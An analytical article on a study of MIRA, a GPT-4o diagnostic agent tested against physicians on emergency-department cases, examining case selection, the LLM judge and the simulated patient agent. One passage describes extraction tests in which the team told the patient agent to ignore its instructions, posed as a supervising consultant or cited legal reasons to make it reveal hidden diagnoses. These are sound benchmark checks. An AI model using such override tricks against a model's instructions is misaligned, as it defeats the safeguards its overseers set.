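# How accurately the AI system MIRA diagnosed real emergency-department cases, compared with physicians

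## What MIRA is and how it works through a case

MIRA (Medical Intelligence for Reasoning and Action) is an experimental AI system that works through an emergency-department case from the first question to the admission order. In a simulation built from real hospital records, it reached the recorded diagnosis in 87.8% of 311 cases. Four board-certified physicians, who split the same cases among themselves, reached it in 78.1%.

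Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on the study, gives both percentages. It attributes the lower one to "a panel of six physicians", which seems to be a mistake. A separate group of six physicians did take part, but the case-by-case counts in the article's supplement fit the four specialists.

### Background

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. On its own it can only produce text, but an agent is a language model that can also use tools. The model writes a request in a fixed format, ordinary software carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing the next step. MIRA's tools are those of an electronic health record (EHR), the software in which a hospital keeps patient data and through which its staff order tests and treatments. The study used a closed test copy of an EHR,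 so no order reached a real patient.

The cases came from MIMIC-IV, a research database of de-identified records from one US academic medical centre, covering 2008 to 2019. The team selected 574 encounters in which the hospital admitted a patient with one of eight conditions, such as appendicitis or pneumonia. Each encounter included the patient's history, the examination findings and the test results that MIRA could request.

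Jakob N. Kather, an oncologist and professor of clinical artificial intelligence, led the work at the Else Kröner Fresenius Center for Digital Health in Dresden. The physician Dyke Ferber is the first author, according to TU Dresden's announcement, *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026). Heidelberg University's medical faculty and hospital also took part, according to BioRN's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026). *Nature* published the article on 17 June 2026.

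The journal also released the referees' reports and the team's replies in the peer review file to *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). In most of that file, MIRA appears as "AIDOC", its name until a referee pointed out that a radiology-software company already used that name.

MIRA's language model is GPT-4o, according to the referees' reports. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, two years before the article appeared. The scores are therefore for MIRA with GPT-4o, and a newer model in the same set-up might do better.

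The Dresden announcement describes MIRA as a "co-pilot", and Kather compares such agents to an aircraft's autopilot, with physicians keeping final responsibility. Both comparisons describe a hoped-for use. In the test, MIRA worked alone, and no physician approved or corrected its orders between steps.

### The instructions and the planning tool

Much of MIRA's behaviour comes from written instructions that the model receives at the start of every case. The supplement to *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Kather, 2026) contains the full text, which begins "You are a medical superintelligence". Under these instructions, MIRA must take a detailed history before it orders any tests, starting with open questions and asking one or two at a time. The history should cover current symptoms, past illnesses, family history, medication, allergies and habits.

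At this point the agent calls a tool named Plan, which takes the conversation and any results so far and produces a list of next actions. The list includes branches for things that may go wrong, such as using CT if ultrasound is unavailable. Plan doesn't order anything itself, but the main instructions require the agent to follow the list strictly. Once the tests are back, the agent calls Plan again to decide the treatment, and it must call Plan one last time before closing the case.

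Plan has its own instructions to request a comprehensive set of laboratory values, including those an emergency department would take on admission, and the imaging most likely to settle the question. The instructions include the example that a chest CT is more accurate than a chest X-ray.

The team also diagrammed the order of MIRA's steps. In a typical case of urinary-tract infection, MIRA took the history, made a plan, requested the examination findings, revised the plan, ordered blood and urine tests, ordered microbiology, added imaging if needed, prescribed medication, checked the plan again and admitted the patient. MIRA's instructions dictate most of this order, which weakens Kather's claim that the sequence is a sign the agent can replicate routine clinical practice. Within each step, MIRA itself chooses which questions to ask, which tests to order and what to conclude.

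The team capped MIRA's conversation at 20 turns, while the physicians could continue for as long as they liked.

### The tools and the "85,000 options"

To order a blood test, MIRA's model names the tool and fills in the fields. The surrounding software turns this into a request in FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard format for exchanging data between hospital systems, and sends it to the server that holds the patient's record. The server returns the result, also in FHIR, in a form the model can read. Six established coding systems, including LOINC for laboratory tests and RxNorm for drugs, keep the names of tests and medicines consistent.

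One referee called this design a major strength because it offers a practical way to connect such an agent to existing hospital software. It matters less for accuracy, since a correctly formatted request can still be for the wrong test.

The tools used in the main test were these:

| Tool | What the agent fills in | Size of the menu |
|---|---|---|
| Physical examination | Nothing | None |
| Blood tests | Values to measure | 246 |
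| Urine tests | Values to measure | 28 |
| Microbiology | Tests to run | 176 |
| Imaging | Type of scan, body region, note to the radiologist | 16 types, 19 regions |
| Procedure search | A search term | 85,257 names, up to 10 shown |
| Procedure | One exact name from the search | As above |
| Medication | Drug, dose, timing, route | 33 routes |
| Plan | Nothing | None |
| Admission | The diagnosis, in the agent's own words | None |

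History-taking has no entry because MIRA does it by talking with a second language model that plays the patient. For the 23 pancreatic cancer cases, MIRA had one more tool that retrieved information from earlier visits and other hospitals. Many of these patients had arrived with a scan report or biopsy result from elsewhere that was not in the structured part of the database, so the team wrote summaries from the free text of the discharge letters.

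That makes eleven tools, which matches the Dresden announcement. The supplement lists a twelfth, CloseCase, which requires the agent to choose between admission and discharge. It probably belongs to a separate, smaller experiment on that decision.

The announcement also mentions "over 85,000 possible actions", including laboratory tests, imaging, prescriptions, procedures and admission decisions. Nature Asia likewise reports that MIRA chooses from over 85,000 options to order tests and plan treatment. About 99% of these options are names of procedures, so MIRA chooses tests from a much smaller set than the total suggests. The table lists 85,257 procedure names, such as "Aorta-iliac-femoral bypass" and "Pancreatic transplant, not otherwise specified". The blood, urine and microbiology menus together hold 450 entries. Imaging adds at most 304 combinations of scan and body region, many of which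 make no sense, such as a mammogram of the ankle.

To choose from the 85,257 names, MIRA typed a search term, received up to ten matches, and picked one or searched again, so it never had to compare them all. The procedures are mainly treatments, which mostly come after the diagnosis. The team put the main diagnostic exception, an endoscopic examination of the bile and pancreatic ducts known as ERCP, under imaging. The large number therefore gives some idea of the breadth of the simulated hospital, but very little idea of how hard it was to find the diagnosis.

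MIRA had to write out its diagnosis when it called the admission tool. Neither MIRA nor the physicians received a list of the eight conditions to choose from, which made the task harder than a multiple-choice test. This is a stronger point in the study's favor than the 85,000 figure.

Fixed menus have a safety advantage because a language model without them can invent a test that does not exist. One referee, a surgeon, thought that restricting the model to permitted actions made clinical use safer. Kather's team agreed and added that a hospital could require a physician to approve any order before it took effect.

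### What came back when MIRA ordered a test

The simulated hospital could return only what the real one had recorded. For each kind of test, the software supplied the earliest recorded result, so that the results would reflect the condition of a patient who had just arrived and had not yet been treated. If the real hospital had never done a test, MIRA received "N/A" or a message that the examination could not be performed.

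A referee objected that this was unrealistic, since a real laboratory would run the test. Kather replied that the alternative was to have a language model make up plausible results, which would be hard to check in a patient with several illnesses and a long list of drugs. He added that real departments also have to manage without a result when a machine is down or a blood sample is spoiled. The reply is reasonable, since invented results would have been worse, but the rule does mean that MIRA could get results only for tests that the hospital's own doctors had ordered.

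### A pneumonia case, step by step

The supplement follows one case of pneumonia in simplified form. The team chose it to illustrate how MIRA works, so it does not show how often MIRA succeeds. In their replies to the referees, the team named pneumonia among the harder conditions for both MIRA and the physicians.

MIRA starts with little more than the patient's main complaint and asks the simulated patient about the rest. It later includes the important symptoms (cough, shortness of breath and fever) in its request for a scan.

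**Examination.** The same request includes a finding of reduced breath sounds on both sides of the chest. Detecting this takes a stethoscope, which MIRA doesn't have, so the finding must have come from the record, where a hospital clinician had written it down years earlier.

**Blood results.** MIRA asks for a long panel of values. These are some of the results, with the laboratory's normal range:

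| Value | Result | Normal range |
|---|---|---|
| White blood cells (thousand per microlitre) | 13.6 | 4.0–10.0 |
| Neutrophils (% of white cells) | 77.9 | 34.0–71.0 |
| Lymphocytes (% of white cells) | 10.7 | 19.0–53.0 |
| Haemoglobin (g/dL) | 13.1 | 13.7–17.5 |
| Creatinine (mg/dL) | 1.4 | 0.5–1.2 |
| C-reactive protein | N/A | |
| D-dimer | N/A | |

Bacterial infections commonly produce a raised white-cell count with a high share of neutrophils, though other kinds of stress on the body can too. The creatinine suggests somewhat reduced kidney function, which matters more for drug doses than for the diagnosis. The slightly low haemoglobin has no obvious connection with a cough. Real records contain many findings with no clear bearing on the diagnosis, and an agent has to decide which to ignore.

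The two missing results matter more. MIRA requested C-reactive protein, a general marker of inflammation, and D-dimer, which helps rule out a blood clot. A clot in the lung is another possible explanation for sudden breathlessness. The hospital had no result for either test, so MIRA had to continue without them.

**Chest CT.** MIRA then orders a chest CT to test a diagnosis it is already considering. Its note to the radiologist, written in the terse style doctors use, lists the symptoms and breath sounds and gives the purpose of the scan as ruling out "pneumonia or other infiltrates".

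MIRA receives the radiologist's written report, which describes a dense consolidation in the upper lobe of the left lung, an area where fluid or inflamed tissue has replaced air. There is no cavity or abscess. There is some partial collapse at the base of both lungs, but no fluid or air around them. The report also notes a calcified nodule and calcified lymph nodes, which are usually traces of an old, healed infection.

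**Diagnosis, antibiotics and admission.** MIRA diagnoses pneumonia, which fits the patient's fever, cough, high white-cell count and new consolidation. It admits the patient, continues the patient's home medicines and prescribes two antibiotics, which the team judged appropriate. Each drug order must be complete. Plan's instructions give a model entry for ceftriaxone, 1 gram intravenously every 24 hours, with the dose, unit, interval and route in separate fields. They also give an example of what not to write, a vague suggestion that antibiotics "may help".

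### What MIRA did not do

MIRA worked from other people's written findings and did not examine patients or view scans itself. Kather says the system works only with tables and written reports, and that handling photographs, scanned documents, handwritten notes and images from other hospitals is a next step.

In the pneumonia case, a radiologist had already done the hardest perceptual task, spotting the consolidation among the many images of a chest CT. With "dense consolidation" in the report, and a patient with a fever and a cough, the diagnosis was fairly easy. MIRA deserves credit for asking the right questions, deciding to order a chest CT, and putting the findings together. These are real clinical skills, but only some of those an emergency physician needs.

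The team's defence is that doctors also rely at least partly on reports from radiologists and pathologists. This is fair for a CT scan but much less convincing for the physical examination, which an emergency physician normally does in person. The physician has to decide where to press and what to listen for, and may notice on the way that the patient is grey, confused or struggling to finish a sentence. MIRA calls an examination tool that has no settings and receives the findings on file. After a referee asked the team to make clear that MIRA performed no actual examination, they reworded the passage. They also wrote that they expected humans to keep talking to patients and examining them for the foreseeable future.

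The physicians in the comparison worked under the same restriction. They typed questions to the same simulated patient, selected tests from a graphical version of the same menus, and read the same reports. They could not look at the patient as they would in ordinary practice, which MIRA could never do.

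## Which cases were used and what counted as a correct diagnosis

The team tested MIRA on real patients' records, including their blood results and scan reports. The patients had left the hospital years before the test, and the team chose the records by rules that affect how hard the diagnoses were to reach. Uwe Platzbecker, the head of University Hospital Dresden, was referring to these records when he spoke of MIRA's "high diagnostic accuracy in real patient cases" (TU Dresden, 2026).

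### From the database to 574 cases

Hospitals record diagnoses as codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). The team's software first extracted the records of every patient in MIMIC-IV who had a code for one of the eight conditions.

Kather selected cases in which both the emergency department diagnosis and the diagnosis at the end of the hospital stay fit the condition. Neither diagnosis is fully reliable on its own. Discharge codes can reflect billing priorities or record a disease that appeared only after admission. Emergency diagnoses are early hypotheses, and some prove wrong once the remaining results arrive.

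Requiring the two records to agree gives a more trustworthy reference diagnosis, the recorded answer against which the team scored every attempt. But it also excludes patients if the real emergency department mistook one disease for another. The hospital's own doctors therefore have a near-perfect record on the remaining cases, so it would make no sense to compare MIRA's percentage with theirs. The test also leaves out patients whose illness misled everyone at first, who may have the most to gain from a second opinion.

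Physicians then used custom software to check each of 600 sampled cases against minimum requirements taken from medical guidelines and peer-reviewed articles. A pneumonia case needed a chest image, for example, and a pancreatitis case needed a measurement of lipase, an enzyme that rises in the blood when the pancreas is inflamed. Two experienced physicians voted on which records lacked essential evidence and excluded 26, leaving 574.

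| Condition | Reviewed | Excluded | Kept | Share of the 574 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis | 149 | 1 | 148 | 26% |
| Cholecystitis (inflamed gallbladder) | 144 | 15 | 129 | 22% |
| Pulmonary embolism (blood clot in the lung) | 90 | 0 | 90 | 16% |
| Diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall) | 54 | 0 | 54 | 9% |
| Pancreatitis (inflamed pancreas) | 53 | 1 | 52 | 9% |
| Urinary tract infection | 52 | 3 | 49 | 9% |
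| Pneumonia | 35 | 6 | 29 | 5% |
| Pancreatic cancer | 23 | 0 | 23 | 4% |

Some of the excluded pneumonia patients had come from another hospital with a chest X-ray on a disk or a printed report. Their doctors could see it, but MIMIC-IV contains only the hospital's own tests, so neither MIRA nor a physician in the study could have retrieved it. About one in six pneumonia cases and about one in ten cholecystitis cases were excluded for this reason.

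A referee suggested running MIRA on some of the excluded cases to see how it fails. Kather declined, saying it would be methodologically problematic to score anyone on a case without the essential evidence. That is a fair reason to keep these cases out of the accuracy figure but a weaker one for not running them at all, since a hospital would want to know whether MIRA reports that it can't make a diagnosis or gives one anyway.

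### Did the filters remove the hard cases?

One referee thought that the team had deliberately removed patients with an ambiguous diagnosis, and another raised a similar objection in the second round of review. Kather denied this, saying that the exclusions dealt with technical gaps in the data and that patients with vague complaints or several illnesses stayed in. According to Kather's supplement, one patient was taking 34 regular medicines on arrival, though 156 of the 574 were taking none.

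According to the same reply to the referees, the team excluded cases with technical gaps and also stays in which the patient arrived with a quite different complaint and the final diagnosis emerged only days later. The reviewing physicians knew the coded diagnosis and asked whether a clinician with only the first day's information could have reached it, which the reply calls a "backward-feasibility check".

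Kather seems to be right about the intention, and the referees about much of the effect. The cases could still be confusing, with incomplete blood panels and misleading findings. But every case had a diagnosis, and the evidence for it was on file. Emergency departments also see patients who have neither a diagnosis nor the evidence for one on the first day, and who leave with only a description of their symptoms.

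The hospital admitted every patient in the set, and each had one of the eight conditions, so the set also lacks anyone whose abdominal pain turned out to be harmless. The accuracy test can therefore count missed diagnoses, but it provides little information about false alarms. MIRA could wrongly diagnose appendicitis, for example, only in a patient who was seriously ill with another condition on the list.

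This is less of a problem than it would be with eight unrelated diseases, because five of the eight are abdominal conditions that doctors often have to tell apart, such as an inflamed gallbladder and an inflamed pancreas. Those five account for 406 of the 574 cases (71%).

Kather defends the choice of conditions by citing the symptoms that bring people to emergency departments. In the US in 2022, about 13 million visits were for abdominal pain and just under 6 million each were for cough, shortness of breath and fever. Pancreatic cancer is the exception. The team deliberately included this rarer disease and supplied summaries of earlier documents for those cases.

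The choice of conditions is reasonable on this basis, but their proportions in the test don't match how often they cause emergency visits. Urinary tract infection and pneumonia caused roughly 1.66 million and 1.2 million US emergency visits in 2022, compared with about half a million for gallstone disease. Yet the test has only 78 cases of those two infections combined and 129 of cholecystitis alone. According to the replies to the referees, the two infections were harder for both MIRA and the physicians, so a mix closer to real emergency visits would probably have lowered everyone's score.

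### A record that stands still

To use a past record as a test, the software hid it and released one piece at a time. For each medical test, it returned the earliest recorded result, or "N/A" if the hospital had never done that test.

A referee called the resulting environment "static" and "sanitized". Emergency doctors often check how a patient changes over time, by repeating a blood test after a few hours or pressing on the abdomen again to see whether the pain has moved. In the simulation, requesting a test again could not reveal a change because only the first value was available. The patient also could not deteriorate while MIRA was still asking questions.

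Kather answered that the simulation does preserve the order of events, since results arrive only after someone requests them, and that the server takes several seconds to produce each one. MIRA therefore can't see a CT report before it orders a CT. But this doesn't answer the objection about time, because a delay of a few seconds has no clinical consequence.

The referee proposed a "Wizard of Oz" experiment, in which a hidden clinician would act as the hospital's computer system, introduce realistic delays, and supply results for tests that the real hospital had never done. The team thought this would be a separate study, because the team's own main aim was a test that others could repeat across hundreds of cases.

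A language model could also fill the gaps. Kather cites Microsoft's MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system tested on published case reports, as an example. The team preferred to leave the gaps visible, partly because a small error in an invented result would carry over into each later decision.

Even an "N/A" reply gives some information. The hospital's doctors ordered a scan of the lung arteries because they suspected a clot, so the existence of a result shows that they suspected one, and a missing result weakly suggests that they didn't. MIRA and the physicians in the study received the same hints, which the hospital's doctors had not had.

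### When an answer counted as correct

Diagnostic accuracy in this study is the share of cases in which the final diagnosis matched the reference diagnosis. A close answer counts as wrong, as does a case in which the correct disease came up during the work-up but not in the final diagnosis.

MIRA and the physicians wrote their diagnoses in their own words, so the team used a language model, known as an LLM judge, to check whether an answer such as "left-sided pneumonia" matched a hospital code with a longer name. For each case, the judge received the recorded diagnosis, the answer, and a "matching criterion", which was only the name of the condition. It returned its reasoning and a verdict of true or false.

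The judge's instructions, printed in full in the supplement by Kather, direct it to consider mainly the criterion and not the details. They include worked examples, among them these:

| Recorded diagnosis | Answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis | Complicated appendicitis with local peritonitis and perforation | Match |
| Acute appendicitis with appendicolith | Appendicitis without local peritonitis | Match |
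| Acute cholecystitis | Choledocholithiasis with possible cholecystitis | Match |
| Acute cholecystitis | Appendicitis with local peritonitis | No match |

A burst appendix is much more urgent than an inflamed one, but the difference doesn't affect the score. The scoring is even more lenient in the third example, where the answer lists a related problem first, choledocholithiasis (stones in the bile duct), and gives the recorded disease only as a possibility. A clinician might well find this acceptable, because the two often occur together and lead to similar next steps. The instructions have no separate rule for answers that list several diseases.

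An answer therefore counted as correct if it named the right condition, even if MIRA misjudged the severity or missed a second illness. The same standard applied to the physicians, so its leniency raises both scores and doesn't obviously favour either side.

### A judge from the same model family

The judge could still have favoured MIRA, because both ran on GPT-4o. A referee warned of "style-matching bias", the risk that a model gives higher marks to answers phrased the way it would phrase them. The referee suggested either having board-certified clinicians re-mark a sample or using a different company's model as the judge. The team chose the first option, and one board-certified physician independently marked a sample of diagnoses.

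The physician and the judge agreed on 96.5% of the answers. The supplement by Kather reports the result as rates and not as counts, but the following counts reproduce every rate in it:

| | MIRA's answers | Physicians' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both said correct | 58 | 55 |
| Both said wrong | 41 | 39 |
| Only the judge said correct | 2 | 1 |
| Only the physician said correct | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 104 | 96 |

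Raw agreement can flatter a judge, because two people who mark at random will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Here the judge and the physician each accepted about 58% of the 200 answers, so chance alone would produce agreement on about 51.4% of them. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that the two covered:

(0.965 − 0.514) / (1 − 0.514) = 0.928

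A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement, so 0.928 is very high.

The separate counts for MIRA's answers and the human answers don't suggest that the judge favoured MIRA. If anything, it was slightly too strict with MIRA, accepting 60 of its answers while the physician accepted 61. Each accepted 56 of the human answers. In another 37 cases with answers from both MIRA and a human, the judge and the physician disagreed about MIRA's answer twice and the human answer once.

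These numbers are too small to rule out a slight bias, but they make it hard to explain MIRA's lead of 30 cases out of 311 over the board-certified physicians as a marking error. If MIRA had really done no better than the physicians, it would have got 68 cases wrong, and the judge would have had to pass about 30 of those wrong answers (44%) without being equally lenient with the physicians' answers. In the check, the judge passed 2 of the 43 MIRA answers that the physician considered wrong (about 5%).

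The sample also seems to have contained many more wrong answers than the main test, since the physician accepted only 59% of MIRA's answers. This makes the check more useful, because a judge can only be too lenient on wrong answers.

### Was the recorded diagnosis right?

Even a perfect judge would produce a misleading score if the hospital's diagnosis were wrong. A referee asked for a panel of independent emergency physicians to agree on a diagnosis for some of the cases, using only the information available when the patient arrived. The team could then have scored MIRA against both the panel and the hospital record.

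The team had one board-certified physician with emergency experience, rather than a panel, review 90 of the 311 cases used in the comparison with humans. The physician had all the initial information at once, including the history, test results and regular medicines. According to Kather, the physician's diagnosis agreed with the hospital's in all 90 cases.

Agreement in 90 out of 90 cases is good evidence that the reference diagnoses contain few outright errors, though it is statistically compatible with an error rate of up to 3 or 4%. Agreement from another doctor was also to be expected, because the team had kept only cases in which the emergency and discharge diagnoses fitted the same condition and in which reviewers who knew the answer thought the first day's evidence could support it. The check can't show how reliable discharge diagnoses are for emergency patients in general, or how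 often doctors would disagree about the cases that were removed. Kather also didn't say in the reply whether the physician already knew the recorded diagnosis, which would make agreement even more likely.

If the physician didn't know it, the result suggests that the hard part of the test was collecting the evidence, more than interpreting it. A doctor with all the evidence on the screen got every case right, while the four board-certified physicians in the main comparison, who had to take the history and choose the tests themselves, got 78.1% right.

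### What 88.9% means, and why other figures appear

Press reports put MIRA's accuracy on the full set of 574 cases at 88.9%. If this is a simple percentage of cases diagnosed correctly, MIRA got 510 right and 64 wrong.

The 95% confidence interval for 510 out of 574 is about 86% to 91%. It accounts only for chance differences between groups of patients chosen the same way, not for the filters, the use of a single hospital, or the possibility that GPT-4o had seen this public database in training.

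If the 26 excluded cases had been counted, MIRA's score on the 600 reviewed cases would have been between 85.0%, if it had got them all wrong, and 89.3%, if it had got them all right. The earlier, automatic filters could matter more, because they decided which kinds of patient reached the reviewers.

The average also depends on the mix of cases. Appendicitis and cholecystitis make up 48% of the 574. Suppose, using invented figures, that MIRA diagnosed 93% of the cases of those two conditions correctly and 85% of the rest. Its average over the 574 would be 88.9%. If there were equal numbers of all eight conditions, those two would make up a quarter of the cases and the average would be 87.0%, even though MIRA's accuracy on each disease would be the same.

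Something like this probably explains part of the gap between 88.9% and the 87.8% that Nature Asia reports. The lower figure comes from the 311 cases that physicians also diagnosed, where 273 correct answers give 87.8%. The team seems to have aimed for about 45 cases of each condition in that comparison, as far as the supply allowed:

| | All 574 cases | The 311 shared cases |
|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis and cholecystitis | 277 (48%) | 88 (28%) |
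| Urinary tract infection and pneumonia | 78 (14%) | 71 (23%) |
| The other four conditions | 219 (38%) | 152 (49%) |

The shared set therefore has a larger share of the two infections the team considered hard. If the same MIRA answers count in both totals, MIRA got 237 of the remaining 263 cases right, or 90.1%. Appendicitis and cholecystitis make up 72% of those cases. A difference this small could also be due to chance. Yet in a side experiment with ten cases of each condition, MIRA's baseline score was 94%, higher than either headline figure.

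Reports also give a third figure, 87.1%, which is probably MIRA's score on the same 311 cases in the comparison with the original six physicians. Those physicians reportedly got 221 cases right (71.1%). The supplement by Kather lists 64 cases that MIRA got right and the physician from this group got wrong, and 14 where the reverse happened. MIRA therefore got 50 more cases right than the physicians, for a total of 271 out of 311, or 87.1%. The same calculation for the comparison with the board-certified group gives MIRA 273 correct cases.

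MIRA has two different scores on the same cases, which is odd. A second full run seems unlikely, because the audit of the patient conversations counts only one MIRA conversation per case. The team added the board-certified group during peer review and may have marked MIRA's answers again then. A language model can mark the same borderline answer differently the second time, and a net change of two answers would be enough to explain the difference.

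News coverage often doesn't make clear which cases these percentages are based on. Nature Asia mentions "more than 500" cases shortly before giving 87.8%, so a reader would naturally connect the two. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* describes the test as covering more than 500 real emergency cases, which is true of MIRA but not of the physicians. pharmaphorum's *AI agents can beat doctors in clinical decision-making* refers to accuracy "across eight test conditions", which could suggest an average of eight separate scores. The 87.8% is instead consistent with counting each case equally, so that a disease with 45 patients affects the result about twice as much as one with 21.

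## The simulated patient who answered the questions

Both MIRA and the physicians took the history by questioning the patient agent, the language model that played the patient. If it answered more helpfully than a sick person would, the scores would overstate how well both MIRA and the physicians would do in a real emergency department.

### What the patient agent knew

For each case, the team gave the patient agent the main symptom, the medicines the patient took before admission, and a written history. The history came from the "history of present illness", the part of the hospital notes where a doctor describes how the illness began and developed. Kather says the patient agent did not receive the rest of the discharge letter or the account of the hospital stay.

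The agent's instructions, which appear in the supplement by Kather, place it in the emergency department of "Beth Medical Center in Boston" and require it to speak like a layperson. If the doctor asks a closed question, such as whether the patient has a fever, the agent must answer only that question. It must answer an open question in one to three sentences without telling everything at once, so the doctor has to keep asking to get the whole story.

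The agent may use only what is in the history. If the history doesn't mention a symptom, the agent must deny having it, and if the medicine list lacks a dose, the agent must reply that it doesn't know. These rules keep the model from inventing symptoms, but they also make it deny unrecorded symptoms that a real patient may well have.

Another instruction tells the agent to ignore procedures, treatments and diagnoses from after the patient's arrival, and never to reveal them to the doctor. Histories in hospital notes sometimes include these, for example in a sentence that starts "in the ED" and goes on to the treatment. In some cases, then, the model probably had part of the answer in its text, with only this instruction to stop it from telling the doctor. Language models sometimes break such instructions, so this one needed testing.

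### The "perfect historian" objection

Doctors call a patient who describes an illness well a good historian. In the second round of review, a referee objected that the patient agent "effectively acts as a perfect historian". The argument has four steps:

1. The patient agent draws on discharge summaries, which doctors write after the fact.
2. Doctors write these summaries as coherent narratives.
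3. A simulated patient built from such a narrative probably presents symptoms more clearly, in better order and more logically than a real patient would.
4. MIRA's score may be higher as a result.

The referee called this a "leakage of coherence". A leaked diagnosis is easy to spot in a transcript, but this advantage is harder to see because it comes from work that the doctor who wrote the history had already done. Suppose a man with appendicitis says his stomach has felt wrong since the weekend, blames a takeaway meal and can't decide where it hurts. After ten minutes of questions, the doctor writes that the pain began around the navel and moved to the lower right, the classic pattern, and the patient agent starts from that sentence.

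In the first round, the same referee had also said that a patient of this kind turns history-taking into information extraction, whereas clinicians have to gather information under uncertainty.

Kather answered that the agent saw only the history of present illness. This removes the most revealing parts of the discharge letter. But a doctor also wrote the history after questioning the patient, often with a good idea of the diagnosis, so the first two steps of the argument still hold.

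The medicine lists show that the patient agent was much easier to interview than many real patients. One patient took 26 medicines, and MIRA recorded all 26 by asking about them. Across the cases tested, it recorded 95.2% of the medicines on the reference lists. Kather cites a study of real hospital admissions in which staff needed a median of 24 minutes to compile the best possible medication history, and 53.6% of patients had at least one unintended discrepancy. A complete medicine list matters less for diagnosis than a clear account of symptoms, but the patient agent worked from prepared text for both.

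### Did the patient agent give away the diagnosis?

The team audited all 933 conversations from the matched comparison. Each of the 311 cases had one conversation with MIRA, one with a board-certified physician and one with a physician from the mixed-seniority group. The auditors looked for any diagnosis or diagnostic conclusion that a patient would not have known on arrival, and found none (0 of 933; 95% confidence interval 0 to 0.4%).

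They separately counted the conversations in which the patient agent disclosed earlier tests the patient already knew about. There were 31 of these (3.3%), all in three conditions: 14 of the 63 about pancreatic cancer, 11 of the 135 about urinary tract infection and 6 of the 135 about pulmonary embolism.

Real patients often know about an earlier scan, so these disclosures are realistic, but they can make a diagnosis much easier, particularly if the scan found a mass in the pancreas. The disclosures don't seem to have favoured MIRA. It received such information in 8 conversations, compared with 7 for the board-certified group and 16 for the mixed-seniority group, which had the lowest accuracy.

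The team also tried to make the agent reveal the diagnosis, using 11 prompts in each of 80 cases (ten cases per condition). In some prompts they asked for every diagnosis that might apply. In others they claimed to be a supervising consultant or the head of department, gave legal reasons, told the agent to ignore its instructions, or asked for the diseases in a rhyme. None of the 880 responses revealed the diagnosis. The agent disclosed earlier tests in 119 responses, 97 of them in pancreatic cancer cases.

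The 880 responses are weaker evidence than 880 independent tests would be, because they come from only 80 cases, each tested with the same 11 prompts. Zero leaks in 80 cases is compatible with a leak rate of up to about 4.5%. The audit of the study's own conversations matters more for the reported scores, because the task did not call for extraction prompts. The extraction tests are more useful to anyone who wants to run another model on the same benchmark.

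Together, the two tests make it very unlikely that MIRA scored well because the patient agent told it the diagnosis. They don't address the "perfect historian" objection, since a patient can give an unusually clear account without naming the disease.

### Did its answers stay consistent?

A benchmark also needs a patient whose story doesn't change with the wording of a question. To test this, the team took 622 questions from the study's conversations and had a language model reword them thoroughly. They then put each new version to a fresh copy of the patient agent, with the same conversation up to that point. A physician compared the old and new answers and found them consistent in 618 of the 622 pairs (99.4%), while an LLM judge found 615 consistent.

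Under the judge's instructions, two answers are consistent if a single real patient could reasonably have given both. A brief answer and a detailed one therefore count as consistent unless they contradict each other. The test is good at finding contradictions, but it would miss cases where a reworded question got less information out of the patient, which could leave a doctor unaware of an important symptom.

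The physician also compared the answers with the written history. Excluding replies with no medical content, such as "Thank you", 583 of 587 original answers and 583 of 588 answers to the reworded questions agreed with it. This standard was also generous in one respect, because an answer counted as faithful if the agent denied a symptom that the history didn't mention. The comparison can't show what the actual patient would have replied.

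These are good results for a benchmark, and they address the concern of the referee who asked for the tests. But they also support the "perfect historian" objection. Real patients forget things and may give a second doctor a different version of the story, so a simulated patient that contradicts itself in 4 out of 622 pairs is probably a more reliable historian than most patients in an emergency department.

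### Was its account too clear?

Kather replied that there is no accepted measure in the literature of how clear or orderly real patients' accounts are. He also cited research in emergency departments, where patients spoke for about 12 seconds on average before being interrupted and only about 20% finished their opening statement. He argued that doctors shape even real histories through their questions. This is a fair description of emergency medicine, but a patient who is interrupted is likely to leave more out. His argument gives no reason to think that real histories are as clear as the simulated ones.

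As a partial check, the team divided the patient agent's side of 80 conversations with MIRA into 1,344 statements. A physician and a language model, both given the diagnosis, marked whether each statement was relevant to it. In every condition, both marked fewer than half of the statements as relevant. The share was lowest in pneumonia, at 22% according to the model and 23% according to the physician. The highest share was 41% according to the model, in diverticulitis, and 43% according to the physician, in pancreatitis. In appendicitis, the patient agent had given all the relevant information by the middle of the conversation, while in pancreatitis, diverticulitis and pulmonary embolism it kept adding relevant information until the end.

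The patient agent clearly didn't recite the whole case in its opening lines, but it had been instructed not to. The share of relevant statements also depends heavily on the questions. MIRA had to ask about allergies, habits and family history, and even the clearest patient would make many irrelevant statements in reply. It's hard to conclude anything about coherence without the same figures for real patients, and Kather presents the analysis as exploratory.

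A stronger part of the reply is that the physicians questioned the same patient agent, so any extra clarity helped them too. This supports the comparison more than the accuracy figure. If the histories were unusually easy to take, 87.8% is still too high an estimate for real patients. The comparison could also still favor MIRA, because experienced doctors are used to getting a usable story out of a confused or rambling patient, and the simulation gave them little chance to use that skill.

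Kather also notes that both MIRA and the physicians found pneumonia and urinary tract infection difficult, which suggests that the histories did not simply reveal the diagnosis, though they could still have made it easier to find.

*AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2024), an earlier simulated clinic that the team cites as a precedent for its own, provides some evidence that the model playing the patient affects diagnostic accuracy. The researchers kept GPT-4 as the doctor and changed the patient model. Accuracy was 52% with GPT-4 as the patient, 48% with GPT-3.5 and 46% with Mixtral, an open-weight model. They thought GPT-4 did best as the patient because it gave more detailed answers. Differences of this size could be due to chance on about 200 cases, but their direction is consistent with the "perfect historian" objection.

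### What happened when the team altered the patient

After the first round of review, the team tested MIRA on simulated patients who were harder to deal with. They ran 80 cases, ten per condition, in six altered versions each, adding a few sentences to the patient agent's instructions to create each version.

In one version, the patient had to tell the doctor, and keep emphasising, that a friend with similar symptoms had recently turned out to have cancer. In another, the patient insisted on being completely healthy despite the symptoms. In a third, the patient was visibly anxious about a possibly fatal diagnosis. Two versions changed only the language, to French or German. In the last, which the team calls "sex bias", the patient agent was assigned a different sex from the one in the record and had to tell the doctor that sex and ignore anything in the history that contradicted it.

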